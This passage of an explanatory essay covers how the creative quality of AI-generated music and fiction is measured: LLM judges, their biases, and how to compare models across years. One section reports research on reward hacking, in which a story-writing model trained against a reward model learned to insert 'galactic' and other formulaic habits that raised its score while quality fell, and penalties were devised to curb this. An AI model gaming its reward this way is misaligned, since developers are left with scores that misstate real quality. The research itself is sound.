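None of the four songs in the table had reached the US Top 40 by the dates of these reports. "Rubberz" was at number 58 in early August, 18 places short, and the other three succeeded in other countries or on a narrower chart. But the milestone requires only a song *good enough* to reach the Top 40, so the forecast has probably come true early. Luck and promotion can easily move a song 18 places, and it would be hard to argue that generated audio good enough for first place in Korea is worse than the fortieth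 most popular song in America.

The qualification "good enough" also makes the milestone hard to judge. An unknown AI song may be good enough but fail to chart because it never found an audience, and a famous rapper's AI song may chart because of the rapper. A Top 40 entry would reflect composition, performance, production and promotion together, along with the human judgement that chose the song from many others.

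Music Lab's design could separate a song's appeal from the effects of fan bases and marketing. Researchers could take 24 new songs by AI systems and 24 by professional songwriters, have the same singers and producers record them all, and release them without promotion, under invented names, to eight separate audiences. A song's average rank across the eight audiences would depend far less on luck than a single chart position does. If the AI songs did as well as the professionals' songs, that would be better evidence about composition than a number one hit, though it would only show what those audiences enjoy.

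## Language models as judges of fiction

An *LLM judge* is a large language model used to score or compare works. It can evaluate thousands of stories overnight, whereas a song takes weeks to build up a chart history and professional readers charge for every story they compare. Developers use LLM judges to rank new models and, increasingly, to supply the reward in training. The best evidence about these judges concerns fiction, which language models can read directly.

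Nobody knows in advance whose taste a language model's ratings of fiction will match. In an experiment by Ismayilzada and colleagues, language models and non-experts rated AI stories far above human ones, while experts rated the human stories higher.

### Scoring a story

EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a test devised by Samuel Paech, uses both ratings and comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test's third version rates a model. The model writes three stories for each of 32 prompts, 96 in all. A judge model then marks each story from 0 to 20 on every item of a *rubric*, a written list of 22 criteria. Nine of the criteria describe faults, so a program subtracts those marks from 20. The tested model's score is the average over all criteria and stories, rescaled to 0–100.

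Suppose a story gets 14 for each of the 13 good qualities and 5 for each of the nine faults. The faults count as 15 each, so the average is

(13 × 14 + 9 × 15) / 22 = 14.4

which is 72 out of 100. Every criterion has the same weight, so a strong mark for one quality can make up for a weak mark on any other.

EQ-Bench then uses comparisons to calculate ratings on the chess scale, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) describes a typical way to get a comparison from a language model. The model receives a request, two stories labelled A and B, and the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response". A program records the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next word, then swaps the stories and repeats the question.

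Swapping the order of the two stories matters because many judges favour one position. If a judge gives a story a 0.8 probability of winning when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, which is a modest win, but a researcher who tried only the first order would have recorded a decisive win.

### Predicting votes on Reddit

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitBench* that EQ-Bench assumes its judge is reliable. They tested that assumption using stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas, write stories in reply and upvote the ones they like. LitBench has 2,480 pairs of stories for testing judges and 43,827 for training them. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the judge has to pick the one with more upvotes.

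Raw upvotes are a poor guide to quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with nearly equal counts. Early replies have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story had more upvotes. Longer stories had won 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A judge trained on pairs that ignored posting time did not exceed 65 percent accuracy on the test, and one trained without the length correction learned to pick the longer story.

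| Judge | Pairs in which it picked the more upvoted story |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Trained to write out its reasoning, then choose | 72% |
| Trained to choose directly | 78% |
| Trained to give each story a score | 78% |

"Untrained" here means not trained on these pairs. All the untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better. Training on the pairs raised accuracy to 78 percent, even in fairly small models. Accuracy fell when models wrote out their reasoning first, although this helps them with mathematics.

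The judge in the last row is called a *reward model*, because developers can use its scores as a reward. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to stories instead of systems. If two stories score a and b, the predicted chance that readers prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88 percent.

All these figures measure how well a judge predicts Reddit's taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losers felt dry. In three of the six sets of instructions they tried on untrained judges, they explicitly asked which story would get more upvotes. A judge could follow those instructions well even if it would rate the winning story poorly.

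The trained judge, a reward model, did much worse with new readers. For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories, then used the judge to pick the best and the worst. They showed each pair to between 10 and 13 online workers, who agreed with the judge 56.4 percent of the time. That is better than guessing, but these pairs should have been easy, since the judge had ranked one story first and the other last out of 64.

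The judge also failed on most other collections of human preferences. Like Sibley's man without taste, it was less dependable with unfamiliar material. It picked the preferred text 67 percent of the time in one of the five collections that Fein and colleagues tried, and between 47 and 54 percent in the rest, which included votes from the text Arena and the expert verdicts in *Art or Artifice?*. Most of the texts in these collections came from language models, and many were edited drafts, whereas people wrote LitBench's training stories.

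### One dimension in eleven

A rubric tells the judge what to look for instead of asking only for a single verdict. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (August 2026) tested a rubric with eleven dimensions, including surprise, originality and elaboration. They used 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five recent models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and so did Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. When the model gave all eleven scores at once, they tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers asked for each score separately.

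The readers' and the judge's rankings of the human stories had a correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.30 only for elaboration, the richness of a story's detail.

| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | τ on human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
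| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.31 means that the judge and the readers put two stories in the same order about 66 percent of the time. For surprise, where τ was 0.01, the figure is 50.5 percent, which is close to chance. The judge's creativity ratings also seemed to measure something different from the readers'. Readers' ratings were most closely associated with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's were most closely associated with elaboration and had no detectable link to surprise.

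Part of the problem is that the judge gave almost every story the full 5 for creativity. All the AI stories got 5. The human stories averaged 4.90, so about 90 of the 100 also got 5 if the judge gave only 4s and 5s. Stories with the same score can't be ranked against one another. A pairwise comparison would have required the judge to pick one story from each pair.

The readers' ratings were also noisy. The study collected 441 ratings, or 2.2 per story. If two readers' ratings correlated at 0.2, the reliability of such a small panel would be about 0.35 by the formula Amabile used, and no judge could match its averages closely. Also, 105 of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian. For the human stories, this meant reading a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have weakened a joke or a surprising phrase. These problems could explain low correlations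 in general, but they explain less well why the correlations were so much higher for elaboration than for surprise, since the readers and translations were the same.

Tutone and colleagues conclude that their language model judge is strongly biased towards AI writing. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven dimensions, but readers also rated them higher on ten. Most of the readers' differences were small enough to be due to chance. On overall creativity, the gap was 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. The clearest sign of bias is in dimensions such as novelty, where the judge's gap was 0.70 and the readers' was 0.15. The study used one judge, so it can't show whether stronger models have the same bias.

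Mathematical formulas did no better than the judge. The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings.

### Judges that passed

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *CreativityPrism*. They combined eight tests of creativity, from finding unusual uses for a bottle to writing short stories and solving programming puzzles, and checked the LLM judges in five of them against people. Every judge they kept for subjective ratings passed the Alternative Annotator Test.

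The test measures whether a model could replace one member of a panel. Three people label the same answers. The researchers compare one person's labels, and then the model's, with those of the other two, and repeat this for each person. The model passes if, allowing for a margin fixed in advance, its labels match the other two people's better than the first person's do in more than half of the cases.

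This test compares the model's performance with other people's, and people often disagree. Suppose each panel member matches the others 65 percent of the time and the model matches them 62 percent of the time. With a five-point margin, the model passes, although it differs from the panel on more than a third of the answers. Tutone and colleagues measured how closely the judge matched readers, and the same model could get a low correlation on that measure. The two results would be consistent, because the judge would be about as good as one more reader, and one reader is a poor guide to what others think.

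The studies also used different kinds of question. Agreement was highest, with a kappa of about 0.65, for unusual uses of objects and for the originality of a story's theme and content. It was 0.40 for the originality of a story's thought. Hou and colleagues dropped any measure on which people's kappa fell below 0.4, as well as any on which the judge failed. Surprise in a short story, rated by two passing volunteers, might have been dropped too. Dropping such measures makes sense for a benchmark, but a pass rate of 100 percent then excludes the questions that were too hard to keep.

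Hou and colleagues also had more than one chance to find a suitable judge. They started with Qwen2.5-72B and, each time a judge failed, moved on to the next: GPT-4.1, then an average of the two, and finally the judge that the test's inventors had used. If four equally poor judges each had an independent one-in-five chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 59 percent of the time. The samples were also small, and the annotators were computer scientists, except on the story test, which came with its own expert labels. Hou and colleagues acknowledge both of these limits.

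Judges do best when the works differ widely in quality, as Hume's Milton and Ogilby do. In *What is Good?* (2026), Moëll gave a DeepSeek model 30 texts from six levels, ranging from canonical literature to anonymous forum posts. Over five runs, the model put 79.3 percent of them in the right level, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. It may also have recognised some of the classics and scored them on their reputation. Moëll tested this possibility but could not settle it.

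An LLM judge can catch a model that has started to produce gibberish. But when a developer compares this month's model with last month's, both write fluent stories of similar quality, and the judge's choice between two such stories needs to be checked against readers' judgments.

### High marks for nonsense

Language models that judge fiction can accept gibberish if it sounds literary. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published by The Star in March 2026, describes an experiment by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as parts of the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each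 version out of 10, and repeated the tests many times.

The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models rated it highly, and they consistently scored nonsense above plainer text. Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. Turning on their reasoning features, which let them work through a problem before answering, did not remove the preference for nonsense.

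The effect also appeared outside fiction. When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, a model's rating of it could go up or down. He also found that the effect could pass from one model to the next when models judged each other's work, as they increasingly do in development.

The Star reports no statement from OpenAI. Heilig believes the company adjusted GPT to recognise some of his test phrases, because the model began to call them a "literary experiment" after he published a similar experiment in August 2025. The model might instead have learned the phrases from his published work during later training. Either way, recognising particular sentences would not remove the preference, and the newer models still showed it with other sentences.

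Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, doubted that people are very different. Readers sometimes admire what they can't understand, and a fair test would give the same sentences to people. Even if some were fooled, a developer would still have reason to worry. A model used as a judge may mark every story that a new model writes during training, so the same weakness can do more harm there than when one person overrates a pretentious poem.

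### A story against its own words

Heilig's sentences at least imitate a recognisable style. In September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini ran a cruder test, asking judges to choose between a complete short story and the same story with its words in random order. The judges were small models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to imitate example answers, and then to favour the answers that people or other models preferred.

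| Judge | Chose the intact story when asked for the "more creative" one | When asked for the "better" one |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitation | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preferences | 47% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitation | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preferences | 40% | 98% |

After learning to imitate example answers, Zephyr chose the scrambled text as more creative 87 percent of the time. The OLMo-2 judges scored near 50 percent because they mostly answered "A" whichever story came first, so averaging the two orders gave a tie.

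Replacing "creative" with "better" in the question fixed this. The new question accidentally asked for the "more better" response, but the two models trained by imitation still passed after the grammar was corrected. The researchers suggest that Zephyr treated "creative" as "unusual", and a story in random order is very unusual. Hou and colleagues measure quality separately from novelty for the same reason, since random words would otherwise count as highly creative.

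Larger or newer models may not fail this way, because the models tested had only seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and came out in 2023 and 2024. Zephyr's choices between real stories were also less absurd. It preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its own prompt and broke off in mid-sentence. Still, the test takes little effort, so anyone who relies on a judge can run it first. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because when asked which story was better, none of the judges could reliably detect that a story had been written for a different prompt.

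The researchers had set out to test another concern, that judges reward predictable writing. Training did make the models' own stories more predictable. Measured with a base model from another family, the trained Zephyr's stories were about 24 percent less surprising per word fragment than stories from Zephyr's own base model. But training barely changed the models' judgments. When they were asked which story was better, none shifted towards the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point on the best estimate. The test used only ten prompts, however, so a shift of about five points remained possible for the most different pairs. Zephyr's preference for longer stories grew more clearly. A developer who uses a small model as a judge should therefore check for length and position bias first.

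### Writing for the judge

A judge's errors matter more when its verdicts are used to train a model. A judge that overrates grand language gives some models a few undeserved points in a ranking, but a model trained on those verdicts can learn to use such language to raise its score, which is a form of reward hacking.

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues showed this with LitBench's reward model. They trained the openly available model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write stories for 12,414 of LitBench's prompts. At each of 200 steps, it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts and learned from them much as MusicRLVR learned from tunes. To check whether the writing was really improving, they also scored it on EQ-Bench, using a different model, GLM 5.2, as the judge.

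The reward rose throughout training, but the EQ-Bench score rose to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The model also wrote notes to itself before each story, and the share of notes that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1 to 59 percent, although the reward model never scored the notes.

A judge that reads one story at a time can't detect the "galactic" habit, because the word is a fault only when it turns up in nearly all of the stories. The same is true of many of the habits Baldo and colleagues found.

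### Adding penalties during training

Their remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model but subtracts points for bad habits as they appear:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalised faults in the story

Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, marked to show which scored above their group's average. It looks for faults that the high-scoring stories share and describes each as a rule that can be checked on a single story. Each fault must appear in stories for at least two prompts. A second check rejects rules that repeat an existing one, and at most one new rule is added each time. A smaller model checks every later story against the whole list. A rule is dropped once no sampled story breaks it.

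Suppose one story scores 12 but has three of the listed faults, while another scores 11 and has none. The first story's reward falls to 10.5, so training now favours the second.

The list reached 15 faults in 200 steps. Here are eight of them, with the step at which each first appeared.

| Step | Fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | Circular dialogue that only sounds profound |
| 25 | Padding |
| 40 | Powers and stakes that swell to a cosmic scale |
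| 50 | A sentimental epilogue that goes on too long |
| 55 | Characters who talk like philosophical treatises |
| 90 | A line from the prompt repeated as a refrain |
| 95 | An opponent or sceptic who is won over at once |
| 135 | A final twist that reveals hidden heroism |

Padding returned at step 45, after its rule had been dropped. Some of these devices can work well in a story. Twists often won votes on Reddit, so the late revelation may be an exaggerated form of something readers liked. A fixed penalty doesn't distinguish good refrains from lazy ones, so it may discourage both.

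| Training | Reward model's score, late in training | EQ-Bench at its best | EQ-Bench at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The first column shows how far the reward model had gone wrong. A lead of 1.26 points means, under the model's formula, that readers should prefer the stories written without penalties about 78 percent of the time. EQ-Bench's judge ranked the stories written with penalties higher.

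Only one other model, GLM 5.2, confirmed this gain by scoring the stories on EQ-Bench, and it was not fully independent because it had also proposed the penalties. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect the removal of faults that GLM 5.2 detects. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other models, and their scores also showed that the penalties helped. They report only GLM 5.2's scores for the stories. Showing that readers prefer the penalised version would require people to compare the two sets of stories.

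As an alternative, the researchers tried to build a better reward model for counselling by adding about 15,000 examples of the faults they had found to the original 30,000 or so comparisons. The writer exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different faults. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 78.5 percent for the old model and 78.6 percent for the new one, so it did not reveal that either could be exploited.

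### Judging as the easier task

There is a good argument that training on a judge's verdicts can work despite these failures. Many people who couldn't write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one. A writer has to find a good story among a vast number of possible ones, while a judge only has to compare the few it is given. If the same holds for language models, a model could improve by learning from its own verdicts, without human ratings or a stronger model to teach it.

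Motwani and colleagues call this the *generation-verification gap* and define it as

gap = average quality of the story a model picks from N of its own − average quality of a single story

A positive gap means that the model can recognise better work than it usually produces. In one test, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote several stories for each prompt and compared every pair to choose a favourite. GPT-5.2 then judged the favourites against ordinary stories. The favourites won more than half the time even when the model chose between only two stories, and they won more often when it had more to choose from. The larger model had the larger gap.

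This result uses GPT-5.2's opinion as the measure of quality, so it might show only that language models have similar tastes. In LitBench's test, online workers preferred the judge's first choice out of 64 to its last only 56.4 percent of the time, a difference of about 45 points on the chess scale. That test used a different judge and different writers, but it suggests that the gap here may be narrower when people measure it.

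Even a small gap could be useful, because training can exploit it repeatedly. But it is hard to keep the model being trained from exploiting the judge's mistakes too. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on scores from a fixed rubric, the scores rose almost to the maximum, but its stories' win rate against the original model's stopped improving consistently.

They made two changes. The first was to replace scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories in a group, and each story's reward is the share of the others that it beats. Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, and the writer can't push every story to the maximum, as it can with a rubric score. But the reward no longer shows whether the stories as a whole are improving.

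The second change was to introduce the rubric's criteria one at a time, every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally:

reward = ½ × win rate on the newest criterion + ½ × average win rate on the older ones

Suppose there are three criteria and five stories, so each story has four rivals. The newest criterion counts for half the reward, and the two older ones share the other half. A story that beats all four rivals on both older criteria but only one on the newest gets ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 1, or 0.625. A story that beats two rivals on each older criterion and three on the newest gets ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5, which is also 0.625. The writer has a strong reason to improve on the newest criterion but still loses reward if its stories get worse on the older ones. By the time it has learned to exploit one criterion, half the reward depends on a newer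 one.

On FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 compares stories, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with added criteria beat the original model 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for a version trained on a fixed rubric. Training with added criteria continued to help past 1,000 steps, while the other methods levelled off within a few hundred. On another writing benchmark, the two versions scored nearly the same, 80.9 with added criteria and 80.3 with the fixed rubric, compared with 77.0 for the original.

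Human judges confirmed this gain, preferring the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 percent of the time. That is a lead of about 150 points, compared with about 180 when GPT-5.2 was the judge. This is much better evidence than Baldo and colleagues have for their penalties, and it shows that a model can learn something readers value from its own verdicts. But the original was a very small model with plenty of room to improve, and a model that already writes well may have less to learn from itself. The human judges also compared the trained model only with the original, so their preferences alone can't show that adding criteria one by one works better than using a fixed rubric.

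A choice between two stories also cannot reveal a habit like repeating "galactic", which readers notice only after many stories by the same model. Motwani and colleagues found that their model kept 93 percent of its original entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, compared with 73 percent under the fixed rubric. But stories with varied wording can still share a plot. Ismayilzada and colleagues had experts read hundreds of stories. To find out whether the trained model's stories had become more alike, researchers could similarly give each reader thirty of them in a row and see whether readers still prefer that model.

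## Comparing models released years apart

Models from rival companies can start to write alike even as each improves. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same requests to 68 language models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. A hundred came from real conversations with chatbots and ranged from creative writing to brainstorming. Ten more came from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people think of original uses for ordinary objects such as a book, a shoe or a hammer.

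### Answers that grew more alike

Each model answered each request once. A neural network turned every answer into an embedding, and the researchers calculated

distance = 1 − cos(angle between two embeddings)

The distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Patel and colleagues compared answers to the same request from models that different companies released at about the same time. A low average distance means that a user who switches companies will get much the same ideas, but it doesn't measure how often one model repeats itself.

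The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers grouped into nine periods of three months each. They then fitted a straight line to the distances.

| Requests | Average distance, first period | Average distance, last period | Change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.014 |
| Everyday requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.002 |

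A distance of 0.50 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and 0.40 to 53 degrees. For everyday requests, the angle narrowed only from about 49 degrees to 47. The convergence was therefore clear on a test that explicitly calls for unexpected ideas, but slight on everyday requests.

Some companies release many more models than others. To keep those companies from dominating the result, the researchers drew one model per company in each period, refitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times. Every line sloped downwards, so the trend probably doesn't depend on a few particular models. However, all 1,000 lines used the same ten objects and the same hundred everyday requests. The earliest periods also had few models, and those points had the most influence on the line.

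Patel and colleagues conclude that models are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks. This goes further than their measurements, because bad answers can also be far apart. If a 2023 model misunderstood the task and listed ordinary uses of a hammer, or went off topic, its answer would be far from other models' answers. Some of the fall in distance may therefore come from models getting better at following instructions. Length could also matter, because the researchers made one embedding from each model's whole list of uses, and two long lists have more chances to overlap than two short ones. They list response length among the things still to check.

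Readers could help settle this by rating a sample of the old and new answers for relevance and originality, without knowing their dates. If the old answers are both relevant and original, something valuable has been lost, but if many of them are irrelevant, the loss is smaller than the distances suggest.

### Scores borrowed from 2023

Models could grow more alike while each answer became more original. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, looked at the originality of single answers and found no evidence of a gain over the previous 18 to 24 months. In February and March 2025 they tested 14 models:

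- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- two versions of Grok, from xAI
- two DeepSeek R1 models
- Gemini Pro, Llama 3.3, Mistral Nemo, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5

None of these was a 2023 model, so Haase and colleagues measured change by comparing their results with scores that other researchers had published for GPT-4 that year.

One test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that differ as much as possible in meaning, and a program scores the average distance between the words. In 2023, GPT-4 did better on average than 83 percent of people. Two years later, GPT-4o did better than only 43 percent. The best of the newer models, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one version of Grok, did better than about 82 percent, which matched GPT-4's earlier score but did not pass it.

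But the earlier researchers used their own prompts, and small changes in wording can have large effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 78 percent of people when the prompt named the test, and better than 49 percent when it didn't. GPT-4o gained only six points when the prompt named the test, so this wording can't explain its poor result, but other differences between the experiments might.

Average originality on the Alternate Uses Task rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3.67 in 2025. Haase and colleagues count this as no change because the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). But the comparison covered only five objects, so a real improvement could easily miss the threshold.

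All 14 models beat the average person on this test, but only 3 of their 1,061 responses (0.28 percent) reached the top tenth of human responses. About 106 would have done so if the models' scores had been distributed like the human scores. The human sample had only 151 people, so about 15 of them set the boundary of the top tenth, and a program rather than a panel of judges scored the answers. Finding uses for a fork is also very different from writing a novel, and Haase and colleagues cite an average correlation of only 0.27 between tests of this type and other signs of creativity.

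Their newest models are now nearly two years old, so the result can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 have improved. Researchers have since run larger comparisons with people. Patel and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of 9,198 people with 215,542 model answers, in which people scored slightly higher on average than models on the ten-noun test. In another, models beat the average person but not the most creative groups, and the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90 percent of one set of answers.

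### Old and new methods before the same listeners

Lerch and colleagues cite a 2023 listening study as evidence that the quality of generated music has improved less than the number of publications suggests. The study tested whether deep learning, which trains large neural networks, had produced better music than earlier techniques. It played music from both to the same people instead of relying on ratings from earlier studies.

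The older technique was a *Markov model*, which chooses each note or chord based on what most often followed the current one in its examples. This version, MAIA Markov, also imposed a plan on the music, for instance by repeating the first four bars. The researchers compared it with three neural networks, including Google's Music Transformer, and had all four systems write in the style of string quartets by Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven. They played every excerpt with the same piano sound, so listeners could compare only the notes and their timing.

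The analysis used ratings from 41 people, half of whom had at least 13 years of musical training. Each rated 40 excerpts of 20 to 30 seconds from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including melody, aesthetic pleasure and fidelity to the style. To compare two systems, the researchers calculated a *Bayes factor*:

Bayes factor = probability of the ratings if the systems differ / probability of the ratings if they don't

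For MAIA Markov and Music Transformer, the Bayes factor on fidelity to the style was 0.18, so the ratings were about 5.6 times as probable if the two systems were equally good as if they were not. A Bayes factor can therefore be evidence that there is no difference, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one, as in Haase and colleagues' comparison of originality scores. The Bayes factor between MAIA Markov and another of the neural networks was above 5,000 in MAIA Markov's favour. Excerpts by human composers had higher ratings than any system's on all six qualities.

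The researchers concluded that deep learning had not overtaken the older approach. But the "old" system dates from 2017 and Music Transformer from 2018, so the study compares two techniques more than two periods. The string-quartet systems also learned from only 64 movements, which favours a simple method with a built-in plan. Results in a second style, piano improvisation, hint that more data could help. For that style, the researchers included published excerpts from a Music Transformer that Google had trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings. Listeners rated these higher on all six qualities than excerpts from a version trained on a smaller collection, although they recognised one of Google's as copying "Carol of the Bells".

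In the nearest later equivalent, a 2025 survey by Grötschla and colleagues, listeners preferred Suno v3.5, released in 2024, to MusicGen, released in 2023. This is good evidence that the best available music had improved, but not that its composition had, because listeners may have preferred Suno for its clearer sound.

McLeod (2023), in *An Analysis of Automatically Generated Music*, attributes the shortage of such studies to the cost of trained listeners, especially when there are many systems to compare. The 2023 study paid its 50 recruits £10 each for an hour, or £500. Comparing four times as many systems would have cost about £2,000 at the same rate. A company could easily afford that, but a university researcher might not be able to.

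### Why the scores don't join up

Putting published scores from different years on one chart is no substitute for such a study, because a benchmark's scoring method can change, as it did in Lech Mazur's story-writing benchmark. Each model writes short stories that must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, seven language models originally marked 500 stories from each tested model against 16 questions, and the average gave a score from 0 to 10. In April 2026 Mazur made pairwise comparison the main method, in which judge models read two stories written for the same ten elements and decide which is better, and by how much.

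The new ratings average zero across the models in the pool. Suppose three models have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and a new model is added that is 2 points better than the leader. On the old scale it would be rated 3, which would raise the average to 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from every rating restores the average to zero and lowers the former leader from 1 to 0.25, even though its stories haven't changed.

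Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore stopped updating its copy of the benchmark. It keeps the final table of 0–10 scores, which covers 50 models up to August 2025. Mazur's first ranking by comparison had 23 models, none older than August 2025. Neither table can show how much stories improved from 2023 to 2026.

A model's settings can also affect its score in the ranking. GPT-5.4 led with 4.04 at its highest reasoning setting and scored 3.63 at medium, while GPT-5.2 scored 3.04 at medium. The gap between GPT-5.4's two settings was about 70 percent as large as the gap between the two models at medium, though the margins of error for the two settings overlap. If a chart mixed settings, readers could mistake the effect of extra computing time for a better model.

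Going back to scores out of 10 would restore a fixed range but bring back other problems. When a judge gives every AI story full marks for creativity, as Tutone and colleagues' judge did, a better model released the next year can't score higher. The judges also change. Companies withdraw the models that served as judges, and people who have spent two years listening to Suno may expect more from a song than they used to.

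Suppose judges in 2023 gave that year's AI songs an average of 6 out of 10, and judges in 2026 give the new songs 6 as well. It looks as though nothing has improved. Now suppose the 2026 judges also hear the old songs:

| | Songs from 2023 | Songs from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in 2023 | 6.0 | – |
| Judges in 2026 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The change in the published score is the sum of two parts:

change in score = (new songs − old songs, new judges) + (new judges − old judges, old songs)

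The change in the published score is 1.5 + (−1.5), or 0, because the songs improved by 1.5 points and the judges became stricter by the same amount. No one can separate these two changes using the published scores alone; that would require having kept the old songs.

### Keeping the old songs

A better design would save each year's songs and have the same judges compare all the years together, without knowing which year each song came from. Researchers would write 40 requests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Each year they would give all 40 to a leading system, save the first song it produced for each, and record the settings. They would need to save the songs because a company can shut down an old system, and then nobody can use it to make new songs.

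Five years of songs make ten pairs of years, so 40 requests would give 400 pairs of songs. If five judges compared each pair, they would give 2,000 verdicts. The listening would take 100 hours if each song lasted 90 seconds. A program could then use the verdicts to fit one Bradley–Terry rating for each year.

Judges should hear pieces by models released years apart side by side. Comparing each year only with the one before and adding up the gains would cost less, but the errors would accumulate. If each yearly comparison has a standard error of 15 points, the total over four steps has a standard error of √4 × 15, or 30 points. Adding up the gains also assumes that listeners' combined preferences fit on a single scale, which they may not.

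Some of the songs should be by people. Comparing the AI songs with forty professional recordings made for the same requests would show whether AI had improved relative to a fixed standard, not just relative to older AI. In later years, new judges could compare some of the old pairs. If they reversed many of the earlier verdicts, the researchers would know that taste had shifted and could estimate by how much.

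Judges in this design may guess a song's date from a hissing recording or a slurred voice and vote for whatever sounds newer. To remove these clues and separate better writing from better sound, researchers could have the same musicians record some of the compositions from every year. To detect a loss of variety, the judges would also have to hear ten songs in a row from one year, then ten from another.

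### Fourteen requirements

A 2026 programming experiment on the LessWrong forum gives more reason to hope that tasks that seem impossible to measure can be measured. Its author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In that experiment, two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, which sees only six pixels in total. One program defends the correct answer and the other defends a false one. A correct reproduction needs a trained judge and a search procedure that plans each side's moves.

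The author listed 14 requirements for a correct version, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. GPT-3 produced confused code. GPT-3.5 got one component right, and GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts blank. The versions by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

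Pass-or-fail results barely changed for years, and then the ability seemed to appear suddenly, even though the number of requirements models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Both can be true because a model that meets each of 14 independent requirements with probability p meets all of them with probability p¹⁴.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
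| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

A pass-or-fail test would barely register a large improvement from 50 to 80 percent, but would make a change from 90 to 99 percent look like a breakthrough.
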